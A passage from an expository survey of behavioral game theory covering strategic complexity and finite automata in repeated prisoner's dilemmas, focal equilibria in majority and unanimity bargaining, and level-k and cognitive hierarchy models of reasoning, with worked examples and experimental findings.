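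### Dilemmas in which cooperation takes more states

The same question arises for cooperation. Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, changed the indefinitely repeated dilemma so that either the cooperative or the selfish action depended on the current state of the game. For example, cooperating might mean pressing the left button in some rounds and the right button in others. A player who wants to cooperate then has to attend to the state, which did not matter before, so a cooperative strategy needs a larger machine.

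When Jones made cooperative strategies more complex in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game Rubinstein modeled, subjects were less likely to use them and more likely to use a simpler selfish strategy. This fits the view that people avoid strategies with more states. But Banovetz and Oprea regard the evidence as indirect, because a dilemma whose actions change with the circumstances is a different game. It may be harder to understand, and players may be less sure that their partners will manage to cooperate.

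### Reading strategies from choices

A larger body of evidence comes from ordinary repeated dilemmas, in which researchers estimate the strategies people use. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed these experiments in 2018. By Oprea's account of their review, five strategies make up the majority of those people use in almost every study that estimates them, and more than three-quarters in most. They are always cooperate, always defect, grim trigger, tit-for-tat, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat alone exceed 70 percent in most studies. None of the five needs more than two states, and they are also the five least complex strategies in Oprea's estimates.

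Dal Bó and Fréchette varied the payoff from cooperation and the probability of another round in experiments published in 2011 and 2019. When either was higher, subjects had more to gain from cooperating and gave up constant defection, a one-state strategy, more often.

The small size of these strategies may not be why people choose them. Two states are enough to reward cooperation and punish defection, so a player who wants to do both has little reason to use more. Size also doesn't explain which of the small strategies people choose. Dal Bó and Fréchette also let subjects pick strategies directly, and *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) reports that they favoured always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger but not win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last action after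 a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0, has two states and as many transitions as tit-for-tat.

The estimates also depend on which candidate strategies the researcher lists. Researchers usually assume that each subject follows one listed strategy, apart from occasional random slips, and compute which population shares make the observed choices most likely. They therefore count subjects who use an unlisted strategy as followers of the closest listed one, and count their remaining choices as slips. A list made up mainly of small machines will overstate the use of small machines if many subjects use larger ones.

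A longer list does not solve the problem, because short records of play fit many strategies equally well. Suppose Ann and Bob cooperate for four rounds and the game ends. Ann may have been playing always cooperate (one state), grim trigger (two), tit-for-tat (two), tit-for-two-tats (three), or "cooperate until round five, then defect" (five), and her choices would have been the same under each. To tell grim trigger from tit-for-tat, Bob must defect and then return to cooperation, and Ann must have a chance to respond, which takes at least three rounds. If each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, about 44 percent of supergames end before the third round.

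This matters most for Rubinstein's prediction that players drop punishment states they never use. While a pair cooperates without interruption, a player who has dropped the punishment state behaves exactly like one who has kept it, so the prediction can be tested only by how players behave after a defection.

Longer games are of limited help in identifying people's strategies. Montero-Porras and colleagues had 188 people in Brussels play 100 rounds, 92 of them with the same partner throughout. They grouped participants by the situations they had faced and how they had responded, without starting from a list of strategies, and fitted a statistical model to each group. With fixed partners, 30 participants mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection, and 32 a mixture. In the first 25 rounds, some behaved roughly like tit-for-tat players and others somewhat like win-stay,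 lose-shift players. After that, the cooperative groups cooperated in nearly every round, which hid how they would have answered a defection.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly record people learning the game. So people may not yet have settled on a strategy in the rounds that are most informative about how they react. Most of the models the researchers fitted had a single state. This is not evidence that people used one-state strategies, because the researchers chose the number of states partly to keep the models simple, and because one state in their kind of model can describe a response to the previous round, whereas a finite automaton needs two states to respond that way.

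In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes changed a player's action. Oprea reports that most subjects used strategies more complex than tit-for-tat, such as punishing only after two or three defections, whereas few did so in the same game without these disturbances. Oprea interprets this as evidence that people accept complexity when it earns them enough, since a patient strategy stops an accidental defection from starting a cycle of retaliation. But the disturbances also make the extra states visible, and some subjects in the undisturbed games may have been just as patient without having occasion to show it.

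### Mistakes in running a machine

A larger machine may also be harder to run correctly. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) distinguish errors in transition from errors in action. A player makes an error in transition by moving to the wrong state, for instance by forgetting that the other player has just defected, which they attribute to limits on working memory. A player makes an error in action by choosing the wrong action in the right state, which they attribute to carelessness. Always defect has only one state, so its user cannot make a transition error.

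In one experiment, 214 people in Heidelberg took a test of abstract reasoning and were invited back on another day to play up to 42 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. Some sessions included only people who had scored above the median or only people who had scored below it, while others mixed the two groups.

Ability made no significant difference to how people played the very first round. Later, high scorers playing among themselves came close to full cooperation, while cooperation among low scorers rose more slowly and did not reach that level. In the first 20 supergames, the high-scoring sessions cooperated about 10 percent more than the mixed sessions, and the low-scoring sessions about 22 percent less. Low scorers gained from being mixed with high scorers, who lost a little. High scorers in mixed sessions were also less willing to return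 to cooperation after a partner had defected.

Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which people copy or learn what works, and those with lower ability make more errors. More errors push a population towards harsher strategies, especially always defect. Consistent with this, they estimate that the groups that made more errors used harsher strategies. If they are right, people may end up with small machines even if they don't mind extra states, because they make too many errors with larger ones. Oprea's subjects did not foresee such errors. They made twice as many mistakes with one two-state rule as with tit-for-tat but put the same price on both.

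The experiment varied who played with whom, not how many errors people made, so the claim that errors affect strategies depends on the model and the estimates. The direction of the effect also depends on where the errors come from. When the computer caused them, as in the 2012 experiment, players became more lenient. Proto and colleagues suggest that players see no point in punishing an error that their partner could not have prevented.

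### Playing against a known machine

Much of the uncertainty in these experiments comes from the other player. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having people play against a computer and telling them it used grim trigger. The payoffs were 75 for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection, 120 for a lone defector and 15 for a lone cooperator.

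With these payoffs the threshold for cooperation is again 1/2, so the best plan is to cooperate in every round when the probability of another round is above 1/2 and to defect in every round when it is below 1/2. Either plan takes one state. The subjects also did not have to track the computer's state, because the screen showed its next move before they chose. If the difficulty of handling states were the main obstacle to good play, nearly everyone should have done well.

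In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 supergames, with six different probabilities of another round. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice every time. When the probability of another round was 0.4, more than half of each group cooperated in the first round, although defection pays more.

More than half of the subjects also cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same supergame. This can only lose money, since the computer never cooperates again after a defection, and cooperating then earns 15 points instead of 30. About a quarter of the students did so in at least three of the 13 supergames that lasted more than one round. The mistake became rarer with experience but did not disappear.

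In another departure, many subjects cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the last round had come. This pattern became more common with experience, rising among students from 10 percent of supergames in the first half of the experiment to 14 percent in the second. Such guessing doesn't help, because the chance that the game ends is the same after every round. Counting rounds also takes more states than the best plan, so these subjects are not economising on states, though Oprea's results suggest that so short a count is only a small burden.

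Duffy and colleagues point out that this affects how other experiments are interpreted. An earlier study by Proto and colleagues treated defection straight after mutual cooperation as an error in carrying out a strategy, but some of those subjects may have defected deliberately because they guessed the game was about to end. Conversely, a subject who cooperated throughout may have been planning to defect in a later round that was never played.

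The robot played grim trigger, which never defects first and never forgives, so subjects had no chance to show whether they would retaliate against a first defection or forgive a player who returned to cooperation. The design can therefore show how well people choose between cooperating and defecting, but not whether they would play tit-for-tat or grim trigger against another person.

The subjects did not understand which one-state plan to use, and a penalty per state does not explain that. Duffy and colleagues propose instead that people judge imprecisely how valuable cooperation is, and fall back on habits from outside the laboratory when their judgment is weak. In line with this, subjects who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking cooperated less often after defecting and earned more. A subject's general patience was linked to first-round cooperation only among the low scorers.

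## Whether simpler strategies become focal

In the models so far, players avoid complexity because it lowers their payoff or takes effort. Simplicity could also matter because of what players expect of each other. When a game has many equilibria, each player has to guess which one the others expect, and the simplest may be the easiest to guess.

### Why an equilibrium has to stand out

Suppose Ann and Bob are patient enough that both cooperative arrangements described at the start are equilibria. Ann expects them to cooperate in every round. Bob expects the unequal cycle, in which Ann always cooperates and he defects in even rounds. Each plays an equilibrium strategy, but from a different equilibrium. In round two Bob defects, thinking Ann expects it. Ann treats it as a betrayal, and they both defect from then on. To avoid this, they need a reason to expect the same equilibrium, and neither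 the payoffs nor the definition of equilibrium provides one.

Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), observed that people often coordinate using something outside the payoffs. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they could not talk to, and 36 of 42 named heads. An outcome that players expect each other to expect because it stands out is called a focal point. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* applies the idea to bargainers who prefer different agreements but all want to avoid a costly failure to agree.

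Simplicity might make a strategy focal, as custom makes heads focal when two strangers try to name the same side of a coin. Most equilibria of a repeated game take a long description, and a player trying to pick the same equilibrium as a stranger has no reason to choose any particular long one. If exactly one equilibrium is simpler than all the rest, it is a natural choice for both players.

The claim that simpler strategies become focal differs from the claim that they are easier to use. *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (2010) gives several reasons to value simplicity: complex strategies may take more effort or resources to carry out or maintain, break down more often, or be harder to learn. These reasons all concern the person who uses the strategy. Suppose Ann and Bob each hand their strategy to a computer that runs machines of any size, free and without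 error. Those reasons no longer apply, but Ann still has to guess which strategy Bob chose.

The two claims also lead to different equilibria. If each additional state lowers a player's payoff, mutual grim trigger is not an equilibrium, because each player gains by dropping the unused punishment state. If simplicity only affects which strategies players expect each other to choose, nobody gains by dropping that state, so mutual grim trigger remains an equilibrium and could be the focal one.

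### Dividing a dollar by majority

The clearest case comes from bargaining. In a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, a group divides a prize by majority vote. In each round, a member chosen at random with equal probability proposes a division. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise a new round begins, with no limit on the number of rounds.

With three players, a prize of 100 cents and no cost of waiting, any division can be a subgame-perfect outcome. Suppose the players plan to give Ann everything, whoever proposes, but Bob proposes to split the prize equally with Carol. Under the plan, if his proposal fails, the next one will give Carol 75 cents, Ann 25 and Bob nothing. Ann and Carol both prefer that, so they vote no. Anyone who later departs from the plan loses out in the same way.

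Such plans take a lot of memory. If Bob keeps just one cent, he can divide the other 99 between Ann and Carol in 100 ways. Every one of these offers has to fail, so Ann and Carol must each expect at least as much from continuing as they were offered. The amounts in a promise can't total more than 100 cents, so each promise rules out at most two of the offers. Promising Ann 60 and Carol 40, for instance, rules out only the offers of 59 and 40 and of 60 and 39. The players' machines must therefore together keep track of at least 50 different promises.

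If the players remember nothing from earlier rounds, each player's prospects are the same at the start of every round. By symmetry, and because the dollar is always handed out, each player expects 1/3 of it and will vote for any proposal that offers at least that much. The proposer needs one vote besides their own, so they offer 1/3 to one of the others, nothing to the third player, and keep 2/3.

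The expectation of 1/3 is consistent with this behaviour. If Ann always chooses Bob as partner, Bob always chooses Carol and Carol always chooses Ann, then each player proposes a third of the time and gets 2/3, is the chosen partner a third of the time and gets 1/3, and otherwise gets nothing. The average payoff is 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3.

No lopsided set of expectations works for players without memory:

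- If Carol's vote were cheaper than both of the others', Ann and Bob would always buy it. Carol would then earn her price two-thirds of the time and more than that when she proposes. For this to average out to her price, one of the others would have to expect nothing, and that player's vote would be cheaper than hers.
- If Ann's vote were dearer than the other two, nobody would ever buy it. She would earn money only when she proposed, which works out at an average of 1/5 against 2/5 for each of the others, so her vote would be the cheapest and not the dearest.

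Baron and Kalai (1993), in *The Simplest Equilibrium of a Majority-Rule Division Game*, turned this into a result about complexity. Their 1990 working paper, *Dividing a Cake by Majority*, treats the bargaining as a stochastic game and adapts the automaton measure of complexity to it. A machine can respond directly to who is proposing and what proposal is on the table, so it needs extra states only to keep track of earlier rounds. A stationary strategy doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so it has one state. Baron and Kalai found that the simplest equilibrium is the one Baron and Ferejohn had proposed, in which the shares are 2/3, 1/3 and nothing. Its payoffs are unique, though its strategies can vary because the proposer may also choose the partner at random.

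This gives the focal argument a single simplest candidate among infinitely many equilibria, but only when simplicity is combined with subgame perfection. Suppose all three players always propose giving Ann the whole dollar and vote against anything else. These plans have one state each and form a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can get a different proposal through alone. Other one-state plans support every other division in the same way. Subgame perfection rules out all these plans, because if Bob did offer Carol half, she would do better to accept. The focal argument therefore requires players to expect that the others will choose simple strategies and will not make empty threats.

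### When everyone has to agree

Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000), in *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, found the same division of labour in a game where every player must accept a proposal. Without complexity costs, any split that gives each player at least what they could get alone can be a Nash equilibrium outcome. It can also be a subgame perfect outcome if there are more than two players and they are patient enough. Agreement may also come late.

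Chatterjee and Sabourian then let the players choose finite machines and prefer smaller ones. With n players, any division can still be agreed in any of the first n rounds, but no later. They use this limit on delay to show that the players must behave in a stationary way. A limit of n rounds makes sense when players propose in turn, because each has made one proposal by round n, and stationary players would then only repeat proposals that had already failed.

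Chatterjee and Sabourian narrow down the possible divisions by adding noise, so that players sometimes make mistakes. A player who insists on 60 cents may now face an offer of 59, and refusing it costs money. With both noise and complexity costs, only the division of the unique stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium remains.

In that equilibrium, each responder receives what they could get by waiting for their own turn to propose. If a payoff loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, three players get about 37, 33 and 30 cents of a dollar, in the order of their turns. The shares approach equal thirds as the players become more patient. Stationary play gives nearly equal shares when everyone must agree, but leaves one player with nothing under majority rule.

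Chatterjee and Sabourian's result depends on complexity costs, whereas a strategy can be focal without them. Their first finding still applies: a player who knows only that the others will use simple strategies does not know which division they will demand.

### Simple beliefs about the other player

Spiegler's (2004) *Simplicity of beliefs and delay tactics in a concession game* separates expectations from costs more sharply by applying simplicity to what players believe rather than what they do. After the game, each player has to justify their moves to an audience, as a union negotiator might to the members. The audience saw what happened but doesn't know the opponent's strategy. The player attributes a strategy to the opponent and argues that their own moves were a best reply to it. The audience accepts the attributed strategy only if it fits what it saw and no strategy with fewer states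 does. If both players' strategies pass this test, they form what Spiegler calls a simple Nash equilibrium.

A pair of grim-trigger strategies fails the test. Ann and Bob cooperate throughout, so the simplest explanation of Bob's behaviour is that he always cooperates, and Ann's audience will ask why she didn't defect. Spiegler shows that in infinitely repeated games with discounting, the test leaves the same equilibria as Rubinstein and Abreu's preference for smaller machines, once a condition has excluded threats that don't affect payoffs.

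In bargaining, a strategy that is simple in one sense need not be simple in the other. In Spiegler's model, players take turns either conceding or holding out. In the smallest version, the game ends after two concessions in total. Each player wants the other to make both, and neither minds waiting. Suppose they make one concession each, Ann on her third turn and Bob on his fifth.

Ann wants to tell her audience that Bob was waiting for her to concede first. The machine for that strategy has four states: one that waits for her concession, two that each hold out for a further turn, and one that concedes. But a three-state machine fits the same events. It holds out for two turns, concedes on the third, and restarts the count if Ann concedes. If Bob was using this strategy, he would have conceded if Ann had held out once more, so her concession was a mistake.

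Ann can avoid this criticism only by delaying her concession longer than Bob delays his. Bob has the same problem with his own audience. They can't both wait longer than the other, so no simple Nash equilibrium has them concede once each. It is a simple Nash equilibrium for one player to always hold out and the other to always concede, because each strategy has only one state.

A penalty on states would have the opposite effect on Ann. Against the four-state Bob she would concede as soon as conceding counted, because waiting takes extra states of her own. Experimenters who find people acting "simply" therefore have to determine whether those people prefer simple strategies, which gives them a reason to hurry, or need simple beliefs, which gives them a reason to delay.

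The experiment in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* offers evidence on whether observers think like Spiegler's audience. Participants looked at records of play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and built small machines to explain them. They correctly identified strategies that ignore the opponent, punish, or count. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, they tended to infer a punishing one. Machines that didn't fit the record tended to be more complex than necessary, with forgiveness and rewards for cooperation built in.

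A leaning towards punishing strategies counts against the idea that people settle on the simplest belief available. After unbroken cooperation, an observer with this leaning will suppose that Bob would have retaliated against a defection, although the simpler explanation is that he always cooperates. The leaning also helps cooperation, since Ann's audience would then accept her reason for not defecting.

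### What people choose when there are several equilibria

In *Task Complexity, Equilibrium Selection, and Learning* (1996), Ho and Weigelt directly tested whether complexity affects the choice among equilibria. Their subjects played coordination games in which each equilibrium divided a fixed prize differently. Ho and Weigelt varied the number of available choices, the number of steps of knowledge about each other's rationality that an equilibrium requires, and the number of steps of knowledge about each other's strategies. All three measures helped predict what subjects chose.

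None of the three measures is the size of an automaton, so the result supports the general idea that simpler strategies become focal more than the version based on automata. Strategically equivalent games can differ on these measures, and Ho and Weigelt concluded from this that subjects respond to how a game is presented. In Oprea's experiment, people asked for more money to carry out tit-for-tat when the instructions spelled it out in four steps. If presentation affects which equilibrium looks simplest, an equilibrium may be focal under one description of a game but not another.

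Ho and Weigelt also compared three models of how subjects learned over repeated play. Fictitious play, in which people track how often opponents have made each choice and respond to those frequencies, fit best. Subjects therefore seem to have based their expectations partly on experience, so an equilibrium that many people happened to play early on could become the expected one whether or not it was simple.

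The most detailed evidence for repeated games comes from *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023). Its 124 subjects wrote down strategies instead of choosing round by round. Each subject set the probability of cooperating, in whole percentages, in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This allows 101^5 strategies, more than ten billion. Each subject played 60 supergames with a 95 percent chance of another round. In the last 40, a computer carried out the written strategy, and subjects could revise it only once, halfway through.

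By the end, 67 percent of the strategies still involved some randomness. Only 39 subjects had written a strategy without any, and 37 of those strategies were exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect. Subjects tended to move towards these three. Of the 38 subjects who used no randomness in the first half of the computer-run stage, eight changed their strategy, compared with 67 of the 84 who used some. Twice as many changes reduced randomness as increased it. When Romero and Rosokha extrapolated the changes with a simple learning model, 31 percent of strategies ended as tit-for-tat, 30 percent as grim trigger and 29 percent as equivalent to always defect.

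Romero and Rosokha call the three strategies "focal", and the computer-run stage makes that reading more plausible. Subjects no longer had to carry out their strategies, so the effort of following a rule can't explain why they moved to these three. But strategies with less randomness earned more in simulated matches against the whole population, and those close to grim trigger and tit-for-tat earned the most, so subjects may have dropped strategies that earned little. They also still had to write their strategies, and that effort could have favored simpler ones.

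Automaton size explains little of the pattern. Without randomness, a rule that looks back one round needs at most two states, one for each action it might take next. Of the 32 such strategies, two have one state and 30 have two. Subjects concentrated on always defecting, which has one state, and on two of the two-state strategies. Almost nobody chose to always cooperate, which also has one state. If a state's output may be random, randomising with the same probability in every round also takes only one state, and a tenth of the strategies in the extrapolation ended up doing this.

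Romero and Rosokha ran further sessions in which strategies could look back up to eight rounds. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect still accounted for much of what subjects wrote. But some subjects who might otherwise have randomised in response to the previous round wrote longer, deterministic strategies, which suggests that part of the randomness in the main experiment substituted for memory the rules did not allow.

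These results don't separate the focal account from the others, and neither does Jones's finding that people cooperate less when cooperation takes more states. Subjects may avoid a complex strategy because they dislike running it, or because they doubt that others will choose it. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to remove the effort of running a strategy, as Romero and Rosokha did, and also vary how simple the competing equilibria are while holding payoffs fixed. Oprea, whose earlier work studied individual rules, examines strategic choice in a 2024 working paper with Guan, *Three Faces of Complexity in Strategic Choice*.

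### Always defect is the simplest of all

If the simplest equilibrium is focal, as Baron and Kalai's reasoning suggests, people in the repeated dilemma should expect defection and defect. Each player has two one-state strategies, always cooperate and always defect. Neither responds to the other player's moves, so defecting is the best reply to both, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium with one state each. It is subgame-perfect and simpler than every cooperative equilibrium. But in the last 20 supergames of Romero and Rosokha's experiment, players cooperated in the first round 68 percent of the time.

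Players may look for the simplest equilibrium among those with high payoffs. That seems reasonable, since an outcome that gives both players 3 instead of 1 stands out for that reason alone, but it means that payoffs narrow the choice first, and by more than simplicity does. Other properties can also compete with simplicity. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* treats justice as a criterion by which people identify a focal equilibrium. In the majority game, fairness and automaton size favour different outcomes. An equal split is just and easy to describe, but it's not an equilibrium for players without memory, because if everyone expects 1/3 in the next round, a proposer can buy one vote for 1/3 and keep the rest.

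The lack of an agreed measure of complexity also weakens the focal argument more than the argument from cost. The argument from cost requires only that each player find some strategies harder than others, and Rubinstein could regard the sensitivity to the measure as a merit. A focal point requires a shared measure. Suppose Ann ranks strategies by their number of states, while Bob ranks them by the length of their descriptions. Ann finds "cooperate for 999,999 rounds, then defect" very complex, while Bob finds it simple. Each may choose the suitable equilibrium they find simplest and still fail to match the other.

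### Uncertainty about the other player's strategy

A rival explanation starts from the risk of guessing wrong. Strategic uncertainty is a player's uncertainty about which strategy the others will use, and some equilibria survive more of it than others. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will play either grim trigger or always defect, and is choosing between the same two. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.75, the totals she can expect are these:

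| | Bob plays grim trigger | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays grim trigger** | 12 | 3 |
| **Ann always defects** | 8 | 4 |

Grim trigger gains Ann 4 if Bob also plays it and loses her 1 if he doesn't, so it is her better choice if she thinks the chance that he plays it is above 1/5. In general, the chance must be at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold falls from 1 at δ = 1/2, where cooperation is only just an equilibrium, to 1/2 at δ = 0.6 and about 6 percent at δ = 0.9.

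Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded in their 2018 review that cooperation becomes common only when it is very robust to strategic uncertainty, not whenever it is an equilibrium. The simplicity of the strategies can't account for this, because grim trigger has two states and always defect has one at every value of δ. A player who looked only for the simplest equilibrium would therefore behave the same at δ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9.

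Yet the calculation depends on first deciding which strategies to consider. Ann weighs grim trigger against always defect and ignores the countless larger machines that Bob might use. She could hardly begin the calculation if she had to allow for all of them. Simplicity may therefore matter earlier than the focal argument implies, by limiting the strategies people think of, after which they choose among those strategies on the basis of payoffs and risk. How far people actually expect others to use one-state strategies is covered in the discussion of reasoning about strategies.

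Strategic uncertainty can also change the prediction for bargaining, making an equal split with one partner the best offer even for a proposer with no preference for fairness or simplicity. In the majority game, suppose the proposer thinks a partner's minimum acceptable share is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the whole dollar, and expects to get nothing if the proposal fails. An offer of s to one partner passes with probability s and leaves the proposer 1 − s, so it is worth s(1 − s) on average. The best offer is 1/2, worth 1/4. The Baron-Ferejohn offer of 1/3 is worth only 2/9, and any offer that gives something to both of the others is worth less than 1/4. Agranov and colleagues prove a general version: the best offer approaches an equal split with one partner as the proposer's beliefs about the others become more diffuse and the proposer pays less attention to later rounds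 or expects less from them.

Uncertainty about others is not a complete explanation either. Duffy and colleagues report that when people knew their opponent was a computer playing grim trigger, only 3 to 8 percent of them followed the theory in at least 95 percent of their choices. These people did not have to guess their opponent's strategy, so they had no need for a focal point.

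## Level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies

Ann's choice between grim trigger and always defect depended on how likely she thought Bob was to play each, but the calculation took that belief as given. Level-k models build such beliefs in steps. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and modellers usually assume that this player picks every action with equal probability. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best reply to that. In general, a level-k player believes that everyone else is level k − 1 and best responds to them. These beliefs can all be wrong, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, where everyone's beliefs about the others are correct.

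Economists first used these models in the 1990s for one-shot games, in which players choose once and at the same time. Separate sections cover later versions for sequential and repeated games. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson studied symmetric games in which two players each pick one of three actions. The payoffs below are for the player choosing the row in an invented game of this kind.

| | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C | Average |
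|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| **B** | 60 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **C** | 10 | 60 | 40 | 36.7 |

A has the highest average payoff against random play, so level 1 picks A. Level 2 picks B, the best reply to A, and level 3 picks C, the best reply to B. C is also the best reply to itself, so every higher level picks C. The only Nash equilibrium without randomisation is for both players to pick C.

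Stahl and Wilson's 1994 study used ten games of this shape. According to *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015), roughly 25 percent of the 1994 players were level-1, 50 percent were level-2 and 25 percent played the equilibrium, with almost nobody at level 0. In *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995), Stahl and Wilson sorted players into five boundedly rational types by how they modeled other players. One of these, the "worldly" type, knows that the other four exist.

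### The guessing game

The best-known test is a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists call it the beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

The average can't exceed 100, so two-thirds of it can't exceed 66.7, and a higher guess makes no sense. If everyone sees this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and continuing the argument leaves only 0, the unique Nash equilibrium. Level-k reasoning starts elsewhere. Random guesses average 50, so level 1 guesses 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2, level 3 guesses 14.8 and level 4 guesses 9.9. (A player's own guess also moves the average slightly. With 16 players, the exact level-1 guess is 32.6.)

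Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 German marks, about $13. The target was half the average for 48 subjects, two-thirds for 67 and four-thirds for 51. Nobody began by guessing 0 with the two lower targets, and only 6 percent guessed below 10. Almost half of the first guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, with few in between, and no more than 10 percent were at level 3 or beyond. The average guess was 36.7 when the target was two-thirds, so the winning number was about 25. Level 2 was therefore the most profitable, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

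The sessions with a target of four-thirds help show where people start. Eliminating senseless guesses rules out no numbers in this version, because any number could be right if the others guess high enough. Yet guesses clustered around 66.7 and 88.9, the numbers that come from starting at 50 and multiplying by four-thirds once or twice.

Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. With a target of two-thirds, the median guess in the four groups fell from between 28 and 35 to between 3 and 10. Nagel found that guesses fell mostly because people started from a lower number, not because they reasoned more deeply. The most common guess stayed about two steps away when measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

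### Best responding to all the lower levels

A level-3 player believes that everyone else is level 2, having apparently forgotten the level-0 and level-1 players considered on the way there. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each level take all the lower ones into account. If a share f(h) of the population is level h, a level-k player believes that the share of level h among the others is

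f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + ... + f(k − 1)) for every h below k, and zero for the rest.

Players thus know the true proportions of the levels below their own, but wrongly believe that nobody reasons as far as they do. The shares follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, in which τ is the average number of steps. The ratio of level k to level k − 1 is τ/k, which falls as k rises. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory, since a player at each level also has to do all the calculations of the lower levels.

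If τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 as level-0 players, so a level-2 player puts weight 0.6 on level 1 and 0.4 on level 0. In the guessing game, this player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

| Level | Share when τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
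| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The level-k guesses continue down to 0, while the cognitive hierarchy guesses settle at about 22.3. Very high-level players in the cognitive hierarchy have nearly accurate beliefs about the population, so they guess two-thirds of the true average of 33.5. The two models therefore differ on whether further thinking helps. In the cognitive hierarchy, each extra step brings a player's beliefs closer to the truth, and the gain from another step shrinks to nothing. In the level-k model, a level-8 player is more mistaken about the others than a level-2 player.

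The models can also make different predictions about whether anyone reaches equilibrium. In the three-action game above, cognitive hierarchy players at levels 1 and 2 pick A and B, as before. A level-3 player with τ = 1.5 expects a mixture of random play, A and B, to which the best reply is A. Every higher level also picks A, so only level-0 players pick the equilibrium action C, and they do so by chance. Camerer and colleagues found the same problem in three of Stahl and Wilson's games. No number of thinking steps led to the equilibrium action, but many subjects chose it, and the model fitted badly.

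In other games, the hierarchy predicts one outcome where equilibrium theory allows several. Suppose each player can take a safe 0.4 or choose a risky action that pays 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. Everyone playing safe and everyone taking the risk are both equilibria. A level-1 player with one partner expects the partner to take the risk with probability one half, so the risky action has an expected payoff of 0.5 and the player chooses it. With two partners, the probability that both take the risk is only a quarter, so the player chooses the safe 0.4. All higher levels make the same choices as level 1. In experiments, larger groups do end up in the inefficient safe outcome more often.

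### How many steps people take

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 24 sets of guessing-game data and found a median of 1.3 and a mean of 1.6. In 60 other games the median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between about 1 and 2.2. They proposed 1.5 as a default for predicting new games. The table shows the shares that this value implies.

The estimates vary a good deal between groups. In the guessing game, the estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 1.6 for American high-school students, 3.0 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists. In one version of the game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person in each round roughly doubled the estimate. The estimate was close to zero when the target was 1.1 or 1.3 times the average. Subjects seemed to have trouble seeing that they should choose very large numbers.

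The 22 percent at level 0 looks high compared with Stahl and Wilson's estimates, which include almost no such players. Part of the difference arises because everyone above level 0 in the basic cognitive hierarchy best responds without error, so any choice that no higher level would make must be counted as level 0. The number isn't absurd for the guessing game, though. If 22 percent of people guessed at random, about 7 percent of all guesses would be above 67, and in Nagel's two-thirds sessions 10 percent were.

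### Why a player stops

Neither model explains why a player has a particular level. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) models a player who compares the cost of the next step of reasoning with its value and stops when the cost is higher. The cost depends on the person and on how hard the game is to think about, while the value depends only on the game's payoffs.

Suppose Ann's first three steps would cost 4, 8 and 12, and every step is worth 10. She takes two steps and stops. If higher stakes make each step worth 13, she takes the third. If the third step also makes her see the pattern, so that further steps cost almost nothing, she continues to the end of the chain. But if each step is worth only 10, she never sees the pattern, because she looks only one step ahead and can't take into account an insight she hasn't had yet.

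A player's limit is how far she can reason, but she may play at a lower level. Alaoui and Penta illustrate this with a modified version of Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and if the numbers are equal, each gets an extra 10. A player who ignores the opponent names 20, so a level-1 player names 19, a level-2 player names 18, and so on.

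Suppose Ann can manage four steps:

- If she thinks Bob can manage only one, she expects 19 from him and names 18, which is level-2 play.
- If she thinks Bob can reason further than she can, she plays at her own limit and names 16.
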